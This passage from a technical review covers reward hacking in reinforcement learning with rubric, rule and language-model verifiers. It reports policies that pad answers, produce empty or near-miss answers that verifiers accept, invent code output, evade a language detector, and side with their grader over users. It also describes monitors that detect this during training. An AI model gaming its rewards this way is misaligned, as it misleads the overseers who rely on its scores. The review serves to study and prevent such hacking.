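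The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. The panel members' F1 scores, averaged over met and unmet criteria, were between 79% and 81%. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, scored 80% in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76% in medicine and 75% in science. The panel was therefore no better than GPT-OSS-120B at matching the experts, and some of the credits that the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

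### When the rubric is wrong

To find out whether the rubrics themselves were also at fault, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the untrained model with those from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

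| Rating without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise faults, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts a good response should contain, but not every way a response could be misleading or long-winded.

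A policy can meet more of the inclusion criteria by writing more. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The weighted share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The number of false claims also rose, apparently mainly because the responses made more claims, since the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the inclusion criteria met.

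The judges without the rubric still had instructions that favored short responses. They had to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. They also rated factual correctness by the number of false claims, so a longer response with the same error rate would get a lower rating. The 78.4% is therefore not a neutral measure of quality, although a patient may well agree that five false claims are worse than two.

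The disagreement was also smaller on HealthBench, where fault criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. When judging without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model on about 57% of the prompts that had a clear winner. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A direct test would be to train a policy on rubrics with more weight on faults, which Mahmoud and colleagues did not do.

A better judge reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Without the rubric, the medical policy's overall rating fell by more than 2 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and by about 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B.

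### Making rubrics harder to exploit

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly omits some of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Every attempt in a group is scored on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is omitted.

If each criterion has a probability $f$ of being left out, a response's average lead over its group shrinks by the same factor, $1-f$, for every response. GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely cancels this. Dropout also adds noise to the lead, with variance

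$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the response's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average. Suppose one response leads by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten. Their total leads are equal, but the sum is 1 for the first response and 0.1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a less reliable signal from a response that depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as a motivation for the method, not as a proven explanation of its results.

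They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked it every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. The table shows the scores Claude gave the policy on two benchmarks outside the training data.

| | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
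| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Ending the ordinary runs at their best point would have given better policies than continuing with dropout, so a developer who can run occasional checks with a stronger judge gains more from stopping early.

The 2-point benefit in medicine is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of these dropout setups, a 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine. That policy averaged 26.2% the first time and 23.1% the second, compared with 23.2% with the full rubric. The 7-point benefit in science is larger than the 3.1-point difference between those two averages. Neither result shows whether dropout helps when the rubric itself is incomplete, because the stronger judge also graded by a rubric.

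*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair the rubric before training starts. A language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. For a question about the capital of France, the response might name Paris but place it in Asia. If a second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds.

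The repaired rubrics gave the better of two responses the higher score in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 74.0% for the next best method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When the rubrics were used to train three policies, each evaluated on five measures, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons. They led in every comparison that corrected for length or formatting, which suggests that the policies weren't just writing longer responses. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, since a direct test would track both the reward and an independent measure of quality throughout training.

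A model that looks for faults in advance may miss the ones that a policy develops over hundreds of training steps. Other researchers therefore update rubrics during training, comparing pairs of responses to find new criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues list this as a next step but did not test it.

### Detecting the problem during training

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment with a deliberately planted weakness. The reward is a normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the response contains a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Researchers can then track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

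A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation started earlier when the rewarded feature was already more common in good responses than in bad ones. Self-praise was less common in good responses, and the policy took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it. The self-praise bonus also did the most harm. The policy scored 42.8% on HealthBench before training, 47.4% after training without a bonus, and 36.1% after training with the self-praise bonus.

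Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that reads the training logs and estimates when the hacking began. The agent sees the total reward but not its two parts. It found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so this test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. After the agent detects hacking, a developer still has to stop the run or change the reward.

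Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and a program calculates how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric. Before training, the model met about 75% of the medical rubrics by weight with the rubric in its prompt and about 25% without it, which left much room for improvement. The difference in likelihood shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so it is a useful sign of when to stop training.

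However, the panel's score depends on the same rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training, so this check would not have revealed that judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

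## How model-based rewards fail in training and how they compare with rules

Rule-based verifiers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers, while language models more often accept wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds on fixed sets of answers and then as rewards. The verifiers that did best on the fixed sets did not always do best as rewards.

### Combining rules with a model

The fixed sets came from four collections of mathematics questions, and GPT-4o judged which answers were correct. On answers from a strong reasoning model, three rule-based verifiers had a precision of about 99% or more, meaning that almost every answer they accepted was correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was lower. It averaged 86% for the simplest verifier, which mostly compares strings, and about 93% for the two that can interpret mathematical notation, one of which is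 Math-Verify. On the general-science questions that Ma and colleagues collected, Math-Verify had a precision of 98% but a recall of only 47%.

Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid verifier, in which Math-Verify checks every answer and a language model rechecks only the ones Math-Verify rejects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several hybrids, each with a different 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning verifier. The table shows the policy's scores in percent. The mathematics columns give the average over six tests, and the science column gives the GPQA score.

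| Reward | Mathematics, first dataset | Mathematics, second dataset | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then a general reasoning model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then General-Reasoner's verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then Huang and colleagues' own verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Although the general reasoning model had no special training as a verifier, adding it raised the score by 2.3 points over rules alone. It also made training take about 26% longer. On science, General-Reasoner's verifier raised the score by 3.6 points, or about seven questions.

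A hybrid verifier uses a model to recheck answers that the rules reject. This can recover correct answers, but it gives no protection against false positives, because the rules reject nearly all wrong answers and the model may then accept them.

### When the policy exploits the verifier

Huang and colleagues made a verifier by fine-tuning the general reasoning model on about 20,000 judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. Among answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

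During training, GPT-4o also graded the policy's responses to 1,000 questions at each checkpoint. After about 450 steps on the first mathematics dataset, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards jumped, and GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply. The policy had begun to give answers with no mathematical content, and the verifier accepted them. The rewards and grades diverged in the same way after about 400 steps on the second dataset and 200 steps on science.

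Huang and colleagues then wrote 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 mathematics problems and counted how often each verifier accepted them. The table gives the highest acceptance rate across six of these kinds.

| Verifier | Writes out reasoning | Highest acceptance rate | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | no | 1.1% | no |
| Qwen2.5-72B | yes | 1.3% | not tested |
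| General reasoning model, 1.5 billion | yes | 25.5% | no |
| General-Reasoner's verifier, 1.5 billion | yes | 28.5% | no |
| Huang and colleagues' own verifier, 1.5 billion | yes | 35.0% | yes |

When Huang and colleagues used xVerify as the model in a hybrid with rules, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% for rules alone. On this basis, they recommend verifiers that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning. They argue that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict.

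That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it in isolation. xVerify and the fine-tuned verifier started from different models and learned from different data, and xVerify's training set covered many more ways of stating an answer. Qwen2.5-72B writes out its reasoning and still accepted only 1.2% of the worthless answers on average, while its mathematics-specialised version, which is the same size, accepted 12.0%. A fair test would train the same model on the same labelled answers, once with reasoning and once without.

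The advice may not apply to open-ended answers either. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that policies exploited non-reasoning judges at every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges also learned to mislead the stronger judge used for evaluation. For answers with a reference, xVerify is a sensible choice because it is small and resisted these probes, but its resistance is evidence for xVerify more than for direct verdicts in general.

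### Putting both error rates in one number

If a verifier's mistakes are random, the gap that remains between the average scores of correct and wrong attempts is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are again the false-positive and false-negative rates. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1, and one that ignores the answer has a $J$ of 0.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what $J$ does in GRPO. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. If the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma(p)$, the average advantage of correct attempts exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma(p)$. In a simplified model of training, $p$ then changes at the rate

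$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything after the minus sign except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Above 0 the policy improves, at 0 it drifts, and below 0 it gets worse. As long as $J$ is positive, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates on MATH-500, which Gupta and Joshi quote. A rule-based verifier had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so its $J$ was 0.90. A language model had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, for a $J$ of 0.50. If half of the attempts in a large group are correct, the difference in average advantage between correct and incorrect attempts is 2 with a perfect verifier, about 1.8 with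 the rule-based verifier and about 1.0 with the language model.

Rules lose this advantage on general science. Math-Verify's recall of 47% there means it rejects 53% of correct answers, so its $J$ would be only 0.47 even with no false positives. *RLPR* allows a direct comparison because it tests the same verifiers on human-marked answers from both domains. For yes-or-no verdicts, $J$ is twice the score it reports, minus 1. This gives 0.90 for rules and 0.84 for General-Reasoner's verifier on mathematics, but 0.22 for rules and 0.38 for the verifier on questions from many subjects.

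A hybrid is worthwhile when its $J$ is higher than the rule's. Suppose that the model's error rates from MATH-500 also held for science questions and for answers that a rule had rejected. On MATH-500, the hybrid would recover 84% of the rule's false negatives, adding 0.09 to $J$, but the model's false positives would subtract 0.34, leaving $J$ at 0.65, well below the rule's 0.90. On science, the recovered answers would add 0.44, more than the false positives would subtract, so $J$ would rise from 0.47 to about 0.58.

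Random errors can also lower the final result. Many training runs penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that, under this penalty, a weaker learning signal makes the policy settle at a worse balance between reward and penalty. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that the accuracy gap persisted in two small models even when more computation allowed many more attempts per question.

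### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

$J$ is not very informative when the verifier's errors follow a pattern, because the policy can learn the pattern and change the error rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the correct answer. They added random or patterned errors to the verifier and compared the effects.

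Systematic false negatives and moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every response written in English. Both models trained this way still got better at arithmetic, but one learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector.

Patterned false positives, where the verifier accepted answers that were close to correct, did lasting harm because the policy learned to produce near misses. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, and the policy stopped improving at a lower level than it did with a perfect verifier.

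In other runs, the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a perfect verifier and 64.3% when the word was a polite opener. When the word was the name of a programming language, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The policy had learned to write code it couldn't run and make up the output.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the average true advantage of responses containing the word. Polite openers often came with correct reasoning, so rewarding them did limited damage. Code came with wrong answers, so rewarding it taught the policy a worse method. If such a word was rare at the start, the policy usually didn't learn to exploit it.

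The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed the policy. In one test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers than when it allowed both sides, but the policy ended up worse, probably because it learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

Real judges can cause collapse without any planted errors. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same empty opening phrase. In another, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the policy learned to return empty responses.

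*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to rubric grading. A 4-billion-parameter policy explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, by naming the features of the request that mattered. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so a computer can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score rewards naming those features and penalises naming others. The policy's true score was 0.731 before training.

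| Reward used in training | True score after 150 steps |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678 and 0.648 (two runs) |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |

Without the penalty, the policy learned to name almost everything. In the first of these runs, the faulty reward scored the final policy at 0.940, but its true score was 0.667. Random errors on 15% of features did nearly as much harm, partly because each response involves ten features and about 80% of responses contained at least one error. These errors also made the reward too low, which would have made the problem easier to notice.

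The judge did no measurable harm in its single run. Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each reward scored the worse of two explanations higher, a check that requires no training. The judge did so 9% of the time, compared with 21% for the reward without the penalty. The size of the damage from omitting the penalty is less certain. It was between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten runs with other software and models, compared with about 0.22 in the original setup.

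A policy might also learn to seek reward in general, rather than just a single trick for getting it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The study isn't specific to generative verifiers, but it suggests that fixing individual weaknesses in a verifier may not be enough to prevent reward-seeking.

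### Why some studies find little harm

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of attempts. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the model's score by at most about 1 point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2, though the uncertainty allows for larger drops.

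Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage, $A$. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is

$$(1-q)A + q(-A) = (1-2q)A$$

At a 20% error rate, the policy still gets 60% of the signal, and the attempts keep their correct order on average. Reversing the results for individual attempts was more harmful than reversing them for whole groups. At a 10% rate, the best score was 0.864 for individual attempts and 0.891 for whole groups, compared with 0.900 with no errors.

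These reversals were random each time, so the policy had no pattern to exploit. When Plesner and colleagues used language models to predict whether the programs would pass, the policy's best score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each verifier had only one run, so the exact gap between them is uncertain.

Even persistent false positives don't always cause harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied programming tests that accept the same wrong programs every time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The amount of wrong code that earned a reward didn't grow over 800 steps.

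In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest one reason for the different results. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions, using a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question. True accuracy reached 97.4% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every question, but only 84.0% when it was the same for all of them, although the false-positive rate was identical.

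The same parameters produce the answers to all the questions, so if the verifier rejects a particular wrong answer on most questions, training on them also discourages it on the few where the verifier accepts it. If the verifier accepts it on every question, nothing discourages it. Zhang's tests have different weaknesses for different tasks, while a judge that accepts an empty response may accept it for any question. Li and colleagues have not tested this explanation on full-size language models.

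Two fixes that removed the same number of errors from the verifier led to true accuracies that differed by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 points at another. The better fix removed the wrong answer that all the questions shared.

### Choosing and auditing a verifier

These results support a four-step procedure for a task with reference answers.

1. Measure both error rates on the policy's own answers, using people or a strong independent model to label them. With 200 correct and 200 wrong answers, a $J$ of 0.50 has a margin of error of about 0.08. If a rule accepts nearly all the correct answers, use it alone. If it rejects many, add a model to recheck the rejections, and measure the error rates of the combination. Repeat the measurement during training, because the policy's answers change.

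2. Probe the verifier before training with empty, irrelevant and meaningless answers, and with wrong answers that the policy already gives to many questions. A verifier that fails these probes won't necessarily fail in training, but the test is cheap. Retraining on the failures can help. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, it prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, though a new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

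3. At each checkpoint, have a stronger independent model grade a sample of the same responses. If the two graders disagree on 10% of 1,000 answers, chance alone can move the difference between their average scores by about 2 points. A gap that keeps growing beyond that is a warning. For open-ended tasks, some of these grades should ignore the rubric, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that a better judge using the same rubric misses the rubric's own faults. People should also read some of the responses, since a policy can learn to mislead the stronger grader too.

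4. Stop when the training reward keeps rising but the independent grades level off or fall. Go back to a checkpoint from before the split, find out what the verifier has started to accept, and fix that before continuing. Occasional correct verdicts may not be enough. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier at every tenth step, it mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse took a perfect verifier at every second step.
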